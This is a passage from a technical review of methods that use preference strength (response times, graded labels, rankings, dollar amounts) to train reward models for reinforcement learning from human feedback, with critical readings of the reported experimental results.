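where $x$ and $x'$ are two random items, $u$ is the true reward and $\hat u$ the fitted one. Because it ignores signs, a wrong direction does not count against a model that has the size right. Doubling every reward or adding a constant also leaves it unchanged. A score above zero does not by itself mean that a model has learned more than order, though. If the true rewards are 10, 9 and 0 and a model spaces the outcomes evenly at 2, 1 and 0, the correlation over the three pairs is already 0.59, because the top and bottom are furthest apart in both. The useful comparison is between two methods on the same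 data. The measure also needs the true rewards, which limits it mainly to simulations.

In the same simulations, Kaufmann and colleagues split the 50 pairs in each trial among five imaginary labellers who responded at very different speeds, and generated choices and response times in three ways.

| Simulated labels | Correlation: Bradley-Terry | Correlation: ResponseRank | Accuracy: Bradley-Terry | Accuracy: ResponseRank |
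|---|---|---|---|---|
| No errors, exact times | 0.53 | 0.67 | 77.7% | 82.1% |
| Bradley-Terry choices, noisy times | 0.53 | 0.68 | 76.9% | 80.8% |
| Drift-diffusion choices and times | 0.50 | 0.56 | 76.3% | 77.7% |

Accuracy, the share of new pairs for which the model correctly predicted the preferred side, improved even though response times don't show which side was preferred. This is possible because the sizes of two gaps can determine the order of a third pair. If A beats C by a lot and B only by a little, then B must be better than C. ResponseRank matched Bradley-Terry's full-data results with 61% to 83% of the labels. The gain was smallest with the drift-diffusion model, which has the most support from psychology.

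Without grouping, when the researchers put all five labellers in one list, accuracy fell to between 70% and 73%, below plain Bradley-Terry in all three cases. The paper's text describes this version as slightly better than the baseline, but its tables show otherwise. Shuffling the times at random reduced accuracy to between 67% and 69%, so a misleading signal was worse than none. A rival method that fitted the times directly with the correct formula did as well as ResponseRank when all labellers worked at the same speed, but much worse when their speeds differed.

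### Real labels: agreement helps, response time does not

The MultiPref dataset contains 10,461 pairs of language-model responses, with four human preference annotations per pair. It also records how long each annotator took and whether they called their preference clear or slight. Kaufmann and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model on one randomly chosen annotation per pair and ordered the pairs by one of three signals. They repeated each experiment 30 times and tested the models on RewardBench 2, a benchmark of new prompts that checks whether a reward model identifies the better response.

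Plain Bradley-Terry training scored 52.6%. Ordering pairs by agreement between the four annotators raised this to 55.6%. Ordering by stated strength gave 53.2%, but the gain over plain training was not statistically significant (p = 0.414). Ordering by response time gave 47.2%, about the same as a random order (47.7%) and clearly worse than plain training.

Response times failed to indicate preference strength mainly because they included the time spent reading two texts, rating several qualities and writing a justification. Within a single annotator's work, the typical correlation of time was 0.47 with text length and only −0.08 with agreement, and grouping texts of similar length did not help. Short clips of equal length, judged with a single keypress, would be a much fairer test, though the time spent watching them could still hide differences in the time spent deciding.

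The agreement result is the paper's best evidence that strength improves a reward model. ResponseRank reached Bradley-Terry's final score with about 30% fewer pairs, but each pair needed four annotators instead of one, so it required nearly three times as many answers. The agreement score also included stated strength, because it gave a slight preference half the weight of a clear one. If two annotators clearly prefer a response, one slightly prefers it and one calls a tie, the score is $(1+1+0.5+0)/4=0.625$.

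Giving Bradley-Terry the same agreement scores as soft labels improved its benchmark score by only 0.5 points (p = 0.314). The scores thus seem more useful for ranking than as numerical targets, but they need to be fairly accurate. When the researchers shuffled half of the agreement values, the version with long rankings performed worse than Bradley-Terry, while rankings of only two pairs held up much better.

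The evidence is weaker for agents that act. Kaufmann and colleagues used differences in simulated returns as the signal on three robot tasks and one driving task, with 5,000 pairs and five runs each. With noise-free labels, the average final reward rose from 5,084 to 5,345 on Half Cheetah and from 21 to 168 on Swimmer, but fell from 2,532 to 2,364 on Walker. Most of these differences are within the margin of error, including that on Swimmer, where the runs varied widely. The most consistent gain was in the driving task, where ResponseRank scored higher at every level of noise.

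ResponseRank discards ties, which made up 26% of the MultiPref annotations. This loses useful information from three-way labels, because the method could naturally place "equal" next to the anchor at the bottom of the list. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest using ties in future work.

### Ranking segments instead of pairs

Another approach is to infer extra labels from the order of the segments. *Sequential Preference Ranking for Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2023) introduced SeqRank, which compares each new segment with one that the labeller has already seen. The better version of SeqRank always uses the best segment so far. If B beats A, B beats C, and then D beats B, it follows that D also beats A and C, so three answers give five labelled pairs. On average, this version yields about two pairs per answer, while a version that compares each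 segment with the previous one yields 1.39.

The extra labels add no information about strength, because they follow from the answers by transitivity, the assumption that someone who prefers D to B and B to A also prefers D to A. The labeller does see fewer segments, since 100 answers need 101 instead of 200.

Comparing each segment with the best one so far, instead of using ordinary pairs, raised the average reward on five movement tasks by 29.0% and the average success rate on six manipulation tasks by 25.0%, with a simulated teacher that never erred. Hwang and colleagues also recruited 35 people. Five of them trained a simulated cheetah from scratch with 200 answers each, and the agents did 47.7% better than with ordinary pairs. Participants rated their satisfaction at 3.93 out of 5, against 2.20 for ordinary pairs, and said comparing each segment with their favourite was convenient.

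If the labeller wrongly prefers D to B in the example, the error can spread to the pairs inferred from that answer. The method also assumes that one segment is always better, so it doesn't allow "equal" answers. Ties would not be easy to add, because "equal" answers are not transitive when labellers have an indifference threshold.

LiRE, the method in *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, builds longer ranked lists than SeqRank. A ranked list gives some information about relative gaps. If A beats B and B beats C, the gap between A and C must be larger than the gap between A and B, but any reward function with the right order satisfies this. LiRE also replaces the exponentials in the Bradley-Terry formula with the rewards themselves, so that the chance of choosing a segment depends on the ratio of two rewards instead of their difference. If each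 segment in a list of three is three times as likely to win as the next, their rewards might be 9, 3 and 1, with wider gaps near the top. These wider gaps come from the researchers' choice of formula, not from anything the labeller reported. The new formula helped the reward model to tell good segments apart, and both it and the longer lists improved the agents' success rates.

According to Katkuri and colleagues, *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning beyond Pairwise Comparisons* (Lee, Yi and Oh, 2025) showed that learning can become more efficient as rankings grow longer, provided that the learner picks informative items. The paper also found that splitting a ranking into pairs and fitting Bradley-Terry to them worked better in practice than fitting Plackett-Luce. In Katkuri and colleagues' own robot experiments, neither of these two ways of using a machine's rankings was clearly better.

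People can also compare whole groups of behaviours. *Better AI models by incorporating user feedback into training*, an announcement from the Finnish AI research centre FCAI, describes an interactive display for doing this. Simulated skeletons trained with it performed up to 60% better than those trained with side-by-side comparisons, though the study had few participants.

### Asking which pair is easier to tell apart

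*Comparing Comparisons* (Feng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) collects new information from the labeller, who sees two pairs of segments, says which pair is easier to distinguish, and then states a preference for that pair only. The first answer ranks the two pairs by strength of preference, a ranking that ResponseRank can only estimate from response times. The second gives the direction of the stronger preference. Together, the answers can carry up to two bits. The labeller never has to put a number on a preference and can avoid the harder choice, but has to watch up to four clips.

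For the three outcomes worth 10, 9 and 0 or 10, 1 and 0, asking the labeller whether the top and middle outcomes or the middle and bottom ones are easier to tell apart could show whether the middle outcome is better than an even gamble between the other two. Feng and colleagues report faster learning and a more user-friendly task for labellers on standard benchmarks, especially in classical control problems where preference strength matters for choosing under uncertainty.

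The question works only if ease of distinguishing reflects the size of the preference. *DAPPER* (2025), which presents a method for teaching robots skills, offers partial support from an experiment. When two behaviours were very similar, people called about 60% of the pairs indistinguishable, and this share fell to zero once the difference was large enough. But the researchers had told participants which feature to aim for, so the experiment tested whether people could see a difference, not how much they cared about it. Two robots of different colours are easy to tell apart even if the labeller has no preference between them. A question about which preference is stronger would avoid this problem, but it may be harder to answer.

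### Letting the training loss set the weight

Hong, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Preference Scaling for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, leave the labels as they are and change the loss. Each pair gets its own scale $\tau$, and the loss for a pair with fitted gap $g$ in the winner's favour is

$$-\tau\ln\frac{1}{1+e^{-g/\tau}}+\rho\tau,$$

where $\rho$ is a negative constant that the researchers choose. The program finds the best $\tau$ for each pair, within fixed limits, as it trains the reward model.

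Setting the derivative with respect to $\tau$ to zero, with $\rho=-0.5$, gives a best $\tau$ equal to the current fitted gap divided by about 1.39. The scale therefore comes from the model's own estimate of strength and adds no new information. A "left" label on a pair that the model already gets right then has a gradient of about −0.20, whether the fitted gap is 0.5 or 5. Under Bradley-Terry, the gradient is −0.38 at a gap of 0.5 and −0.007 at a gap of 5. Compared with Bradley-Terry, the new loss has a weaker gradient on pairs that look close and a stronger one on pairs that look clear, which exaggerates the differences the model has already found.

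This can help if the model's initial estimate of strength is roughly right. On three simulated robot tasks with ten runs each, the final return rose from 2,724 to 2,875 on Half Cheetah, from 2,918 to 3,177 on Ant and from 1,325 to 1,692 on Hopper. The accuracy of the reward models hardly changed, however. On Ant, the learned scales rose steadily with the true gap. Since the labels recorded only the direction of each preference, the network must have learned this pattern by generalising across pairs, as ordinary reward models also do to some extent.

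However, the stretched gaps can misrepresent how much better one clip is than another. Suppose labellers follow Bradley-Terry and choose the better clip 60% of the time in one pair and 95% in another, so the true gaps are 0.41 and 2.94. With $\rho=-0.5$ and limits of 0.1 and 5 on the scale, the loss is lowest at gaps of 0.04 and 14.7. The larger gap is now about 360 times the smaller one instead of seven times. An agent that uses these rewards to decide whether to take a gamble could choose badly, even if the same rewards help it learn to run.

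## Graded labels in large language-model datasets

Wilde and colleagues tested their slider on 32 people. Developers of language models have collected far more graded comparisons, and their text datasets are the largest in which people have recorded how strong their preferences are. For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta gathered more than 1.4 million comparisons. Annotators chose the better of two responses to a prompt, then rated it significantly better, better, slightly better, or "negligibly better / unsure".

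Developers have often thrown the grades away. Some early work on language models used an eight-point scale but reduced the answers to a two-way choice for training, according to Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) reports that the developers of Llama 3 merged the top two grades and discarded all pairs with lower ones.

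Results from text carry over only partly to clips of behaviour. A reward model for text gives one score to a whole response, whereas an agent's reward is a sum over time steps. Text reward models also start from a language model that already encodes a good deal about the subject, while a robot's reward model may have to learn everything from a few hundred labels. Most tests on text measure how often the reward model scores the better response higher, which can show that grades help a model learn which response is preferred, but not that the differences between its rewards are the right size.

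### Four ways to train on a grade

The plain Bradley-Terry loss for a pair is $-\ln F(g)$, where $F$ is the logistic function and $g$ is the fitted gap in favour of the preferred response. This loss does not include the grade, but researchers have added it in four main ways.

Meta subtracted a margin $m$ from the gap $g$, giving the loss $-\ln F(g-m)$. In the version with larger margins, of the two it tested, $m$ was 3, 2, 1 or 0, from the strongest grade to the weakest. For Nvidia's *HelpSteer2-Preference* dataset, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) instead multiplied the whole loss by a weight $w$, giving $-w\ln F(g)$, with $w=3$ for "much better", 2 for "better" and 1 for "slightly better". Others turn each grade into a soft label $p$. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65 as typical values for four grades.

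Afsharrad and colleagues propose ordinal regression, a standard statistical method for answers in ordered categories. It extends the two-threshold tie model to more levels, with one interval of the perceived gap for each grade. If a grade covers the interval from $a$ to $b$, its probability is

$$P=F(b-g)-F(a-g),$$

and the loss is $-\ln P$. With $K$ grades on each side and an "equal" answer in the middle, there are $2K$ thresholds. For $K=1$ and thresholds at $\alpha$ and $-\alpha$, this is exactly the Rao-Kupper model. The training program learns the thresholds together with the rewards, so nobody has to choose them by hand.

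Suppose the reward model already scores the preferred response 2 higher than the other. The table shows the gradient for two possible grades, assuming the learned thresholds are 1, 2 and 3. A negative gradient widens the gap between the scores.

| Loss | "Slightly better" | "Much better" |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley-Terry | −0.12 | −0.12 |
| Margin of 1 or 3 | −0.27 | −0.73 |
| Weight of 1 or 3 | −0.12 | −0.36 |
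| Soft label of 0.75 or 0.95 | +0.13 | −0.07 |
| Ordinal regression | +0.23 | −0.73 |

With a margin, no grade narrows the gap between the two responses' scores. Even "slightly better" pushes the scores apart more than twice as strongly as a plain label does, so the margin acts as a rough minimum for the gap but not a maximum.

A weight of 3 has the same effect as entering the pair three times. It gives strong preferences more influence on training, but it does not necessarily make their gaps larger. If 88 annotators call one response much better and 12 say the same of the other, every vote has a weight of 3 and the fitted gap is still about 2. The gap grows only if the minority feels less strongly than the majority. If those 12 answer "slightly better" instead, the weighted votes are 264 to 12 and the gap rises to 3.1.

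Soft labels and ordinal regression can narrow a reward gap that is too wide for the grade. A soft label of 0.75 moves the gap towards 1.10 and one of 0.95 moves it towards 2.94, however much the responses differ. In ordinal regression, "slightly better" moves the gap towards the middle of its interval, here 1.5. "Much better" has no upper threshold, and its loss is the same as Meta's with a margin of 3, so ordinal regression differs from Meta's method mainly in the lower grades.

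Afsharrad and colleagues prove in their Theorem 3.1 that if a model with learned thresholds places every training pair in the right interval, multiplying all rewards and thresholds by the same number above 1 always lowers the loss. Training would therefore never settle on a scale, which they prevent by penalising large thresholds. The training settings then largely determine the overall scale, as they do when a plain Bradley-Terry model is fitted to labels from an error-free teacher.

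### Early results with margins and weights

A helpfulness reward model trained without Meta's grades picked the preferred response in 79.1% of the "significantly better" pairs in a test set, but in only 54.5% of the weakest ones, which suggests that the grades do reflect how clear a preference is. Training with margins based on the grades raised average accuracy only slightly, from 62.5% to 62.9% with large margins and 63.0% with margins a third as big. The large margins raised accuracy on the clearest pairs to 80.7% but slightly lowered it on the closest. They also pushed the scores towards two extremes, and Meta's researchers warned that reinforcement learning can be sensitive to such a change.

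For HelpSteer2-Preference, three to five annotators usually graded each pair of responses. Wang and colleagues left out the "equal" option to stop annotators from avoiding a choice. Agreement on direction and strength was only moderate, at 0.489 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers then kept the three most similar answers for each pair, averaged them, and discarded pairs on which these three still differed widely. Even without an "equal" option, 22% of pairs had an average that rounded to zero, as happens when two people slightly prefer one response and a third slightly prefers the other, and the researchers discarded these too. Agreement rose to 0.878, but much of this rise is an automatic result of keeping the most similar answers.

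The final dataset had 7,118 pairs. Wang and colleagues tested reward models on RewardBench, a 2,985-prompt predecessor of the benchmark that Kaufmann and colleagues used. A 70-billion-parameter model scored 91.5 with the plain loss, 91.5 with margins and 92.7 with weights. When they first trained the model on separate helpfulness ratings, the scores were 92.7, 93.0 and 93.7, in the same order. The model with weights scored highest both times, but its lead of about one point is weak evidence because the researchers also used RewardBench to choose which saved version of each model to report.

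The gain nearly disappeared when they trained language models on the same pairs by direct preference optimisation. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts, the three losses produced win rates of 52.8%, 52.6% and 52.9%, each with a margin of error of nearly three points. Kaufmann and colleagues likewise found no significant benefit from stated strength in MultiPref.

### From soft labels to learned thresholds

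Liu and colleagues gave the first general argument that finer labels should help. They assume that a graded answer, stored as a number from 0 to 1, equals on average the share of people who prefer the first response. If this share is 80%, two-way labels are 1 in 80% of cases and 0 in the rest, with a variance of 0.16. Three-way labels could be 1 in 60% of cases and 0.5 in 40%, with the same average but a variance of only 0.06. A scale that includes 0.8 could remove the variance.

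The cross-entropy loss is linear in the label, so two-way and finer labels give the same loss on average. Liu and colleagues prove that replacing two-way labels with finer ones never increases the Rademacher complexity, which measures how easily a model can fit random noise. A lower value gives a better guarantee of the model's performance on new data.

The proof assumes that annotators are right, on average, about how many people would agree with them. Liu and colleagues suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means that 75% of the population would prefer the response. This would give the grades a clear meaning, but they would measure how many people prefer a response rather than how strongly they prefer it, so correcting an obvious spelling mistake would earn the top grade.

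They tested the idea with labels from a large reward model, which satisfied the assumption by construction. The table shows the accuracy of two small reward models on RewardBench.

| Labels | Llama, 1 billion parameters | Gemma, 2 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Two-way | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| Three-way | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Five levels | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Exact probabilities | 81.9% | 87.0% |

Adding the middle answer achieved between two thirds and three quarters of the improvement that exact probabilities did, and two further levels added less than a point. On new pairs from the same source as the training data, the type of label made a difference of less than one point.

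In 2024, Liu and colleagues argued against extending the tie model to five levels because researchers would have to tune several thresholds by hand. Afsharrad and colleagues answered this objection in March 2026 by learning the thresholds during training. They trained three language models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, and tested them on RewardBench and on RM-Bench, another test of reward models. Averaging their results over the six combinations of model and dataset gives these scores:

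| Loss | RM-Bench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| Margin | 62.8 | 75.4 |
| Weight | 62.0 | 76.8 |
| Soft label | 59.9 | 73.8 |
| Ordinal regression, symmetric thresholds | 63.8 | 78.5 |

Symmetric ordinal regression had the best average score in seven of the twelve comparisons. It led the next-best loss by one to two points, and each result comes from a single training run. Two other versions, one with separate thresholds for each side and one with a different penalty, did no better on average than Meta's margins, so a sound statistical model of the labels does not guarantee a better reward model.

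These results do not include plain Bradley-Terry, the most important comparison for judging how much grades help. Afsharrad and colleagues report it separately for one model trained on HelpSteer2. The model made 433 errors on RewardBench with plain training and 282 with symmetric ordinal regression, a reduction of 35%. On 2,985 prompts, this would raise accuracy from about 85% to 91%. But in the main results, the same model trained with symmetric ordinal regression on the same dataset scored only 84, with two of the four categories at 80 or below. The main results weight the categories equally, but this is unlikely to explain the whole difference. The gain over plain training could be around five points, but one pair of runs with this discrepancy is not enough to establish that.

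The average size of an error, measured by how much higher the reward model scored the wrong response, also fell from 3.83 to 0.50. Most of this drop may come from a change of scale. The penalty on thresholds keeps all the rewards small, and dividing the plain model's rewards by 7.6 would have shrunk its errors just as much without correcting any of them. A fairer test would divide each model's errors by its typical reward gap.

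The ordinal model can also predict the grade itself. On validation data from HelpSteer3, it was within one level of the annotators' grade about 85% of the time and exactly right about 55% of the time, on a scale from −3 to 3. On the HelpSteer2 test set, the figures were 72.5% and 29.7%. Wang and colleagues report that 22% of the pairs in HelpSteer2 had an average grade of zero and 33% had a slight preference, so a model that always predicted "equal" would be within one level about 55% of the time. The ordinal model has therefore learned something about preference strength, but less than one would think from the 72.5% alone.

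Afsharrad and colleagues compared this with fitting thresholds to reward models already trained with the other three losses. The resulting predictions were within one level of the label 37% to 49% of the time, which is worse than always predicting "equal". This is poor evidence that thresholds and rewards must be learned together, because the later fitting evidently worked badly.

To test the effect of wrong grades, they moved every training label one level up or down at random, so that "slightly better" became either "equal" or "better". The model trained on these labels scored 84.6 on RewardBench, compared with 84.3 for the original labels. They interpret this as robustness to careless grading. The result also suggests that precise grades contribute little to this kind of accuracy, since the change seldom affected which response was marked as better. When they moved only 75% of the labels,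 the score was 80.8, so differences of a few points between runs may well be due to chance.

### Asking for an amount of money

*Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (2026) notes that people find it hard to report exact values, but often find it easier to call a preference strong or weak. Whitfill and Slocum still want exact values, because grades have no fixed size. "Much better" is not defined as three times "slightly better", whereas a $5 improvement should be worth five $1 improvements. Halpern and colleagues point out that a model trained on comparisons may still come close to the best one, despite Whitfill and Slocum's impossibility theorem. Only experiments can therefore show how useful dollar amounts are in practice.

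Whitfill and Slocum's dataset, CardinalPrefs, contains over 25,000 judgements by five labellers on pairs of chatbot responses. For each pair, the labeller chose the better response and entered the most they would happily pay to get it instead of the other. Whitfill and Slocum trained the gap $g$ between the two responses' rewards to match this amount, $w$, using the loss $(g-w)^2$. If the gap is currently 2, training widens it when the amount is 3 and narrows it when the amount is 0.5.

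The payments were hypothetical. Whitfill and Slocum cite research in which hypothetical and real payments gave broadly similar results, but those studies concerned ordinary goods. Labellers may have to imagine the value of an answer to a question they would never have asked. Some labellers gave values relative to a reference improvement instead of in dollars, and the dataset combines the two. Dividing each labeller's values by the standard deviation of those values puts them on a common scale, but removes any real difference in how much labellers care overall.

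The published examples do not show whether the values measure how important a difference is or how easy it is to see. In a pair with a value of 6.34, one response explains common data structures and the other is only a spreadsheet error message. In a pair with a value of 0.13, both responses explain what a nuclear family is. The difference in the first pair is both more important and easier to see. Pairs with an obvious spelling mistake or a hidden medical error would test this better. Each training item also had only one labeller, and on a small shared set the labellers agreed about 67% of the time.

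Whitfill and Slocum's main evidence for the quality of the amounts is a 56% lower squared error on held-out amounts, but this measure favours the method trained on it. Suppose the amounts average zero and have a variance of 1. A model that always predicts zero has a squared error of 1, while a model whose predictions vary as much as the amounts but are unrelated to them has a squared error of 2. The first model's error is 50% lower, although neither model's predictions contain any information about strength. Training on squared error, unlike training on choices, teaches a model to make cautious predictions like the first model's. The researchers matched the spread of the amounts to that of Bradley-Terry models, which prevents a mismatch of units but doesn't remove this advantage. The correlation between predicted and stated amounts would have been a fairer measure.

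Their best evidence comes from a small experiment with a different measure of success. They used pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, so that a labeller could judge each model as a whole. Labellers compared the responses, stated amounts, and said which model they preferred overall. Training on amounts favoured the preferred model in 90.3% of 401 cases, and training on choices did so in 83.3% (p < 0.01). The two methods favoured different models in 48 cases and the same model in the other 353. The researchers had piloted several designs and expanded this one after it looked promising, so the advantage of amounts may be somewhat exaggerated.

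In a simulation where a reward model supplied the exact strength of each preference, training on these strengths produced a mean reward about 50% higher than training on choices alone. It also reached a higher reward after 2,000 training steps than training on choices did after 14,000. Accurate strength labels can therefore help a great deal, but the simulation did not test how accurately people can provide them.

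With the labellers' real amounts, the gains were smaller:

| Measure | Trained on choices | Trained on amounts |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers the labeller's choice | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, weighted by stated amount | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| The same, weighted by importance | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Differences of substance only | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Differences of style only | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins on Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

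Training on amounts did better where more was at stake and worse on style, which fits Whitfill and Slocum's argument. The importance ratings came from the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so that row does not depend on the labellers' own amounts. But both models were close to chance on direction, and the result depended heavily on how strongly training constrained the model to its original behaviour. With a weaker constraint, accuracy was 50% for the model trained on choices and 65% for the one trained on amounts, but with a stronger constraint it was 34% for both, well below chance. The lead on Arena-Hard is about ten prompts out of 500, which could be luck, and scores on three tests of knowledge and reasoning hardly differed.

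The labellers said that stating an amount made each item take roughly 6% to 10% longer. Whitfill and Slocum call this anecdotal, but it is plausible for text, because labellers spend most of their time reading. The relative increase would be larger for clips. The contractors in 2017 needed only three to five seconds per pair, so two extra seconds to enter a number would lengthen each answer by 40% to 67%.
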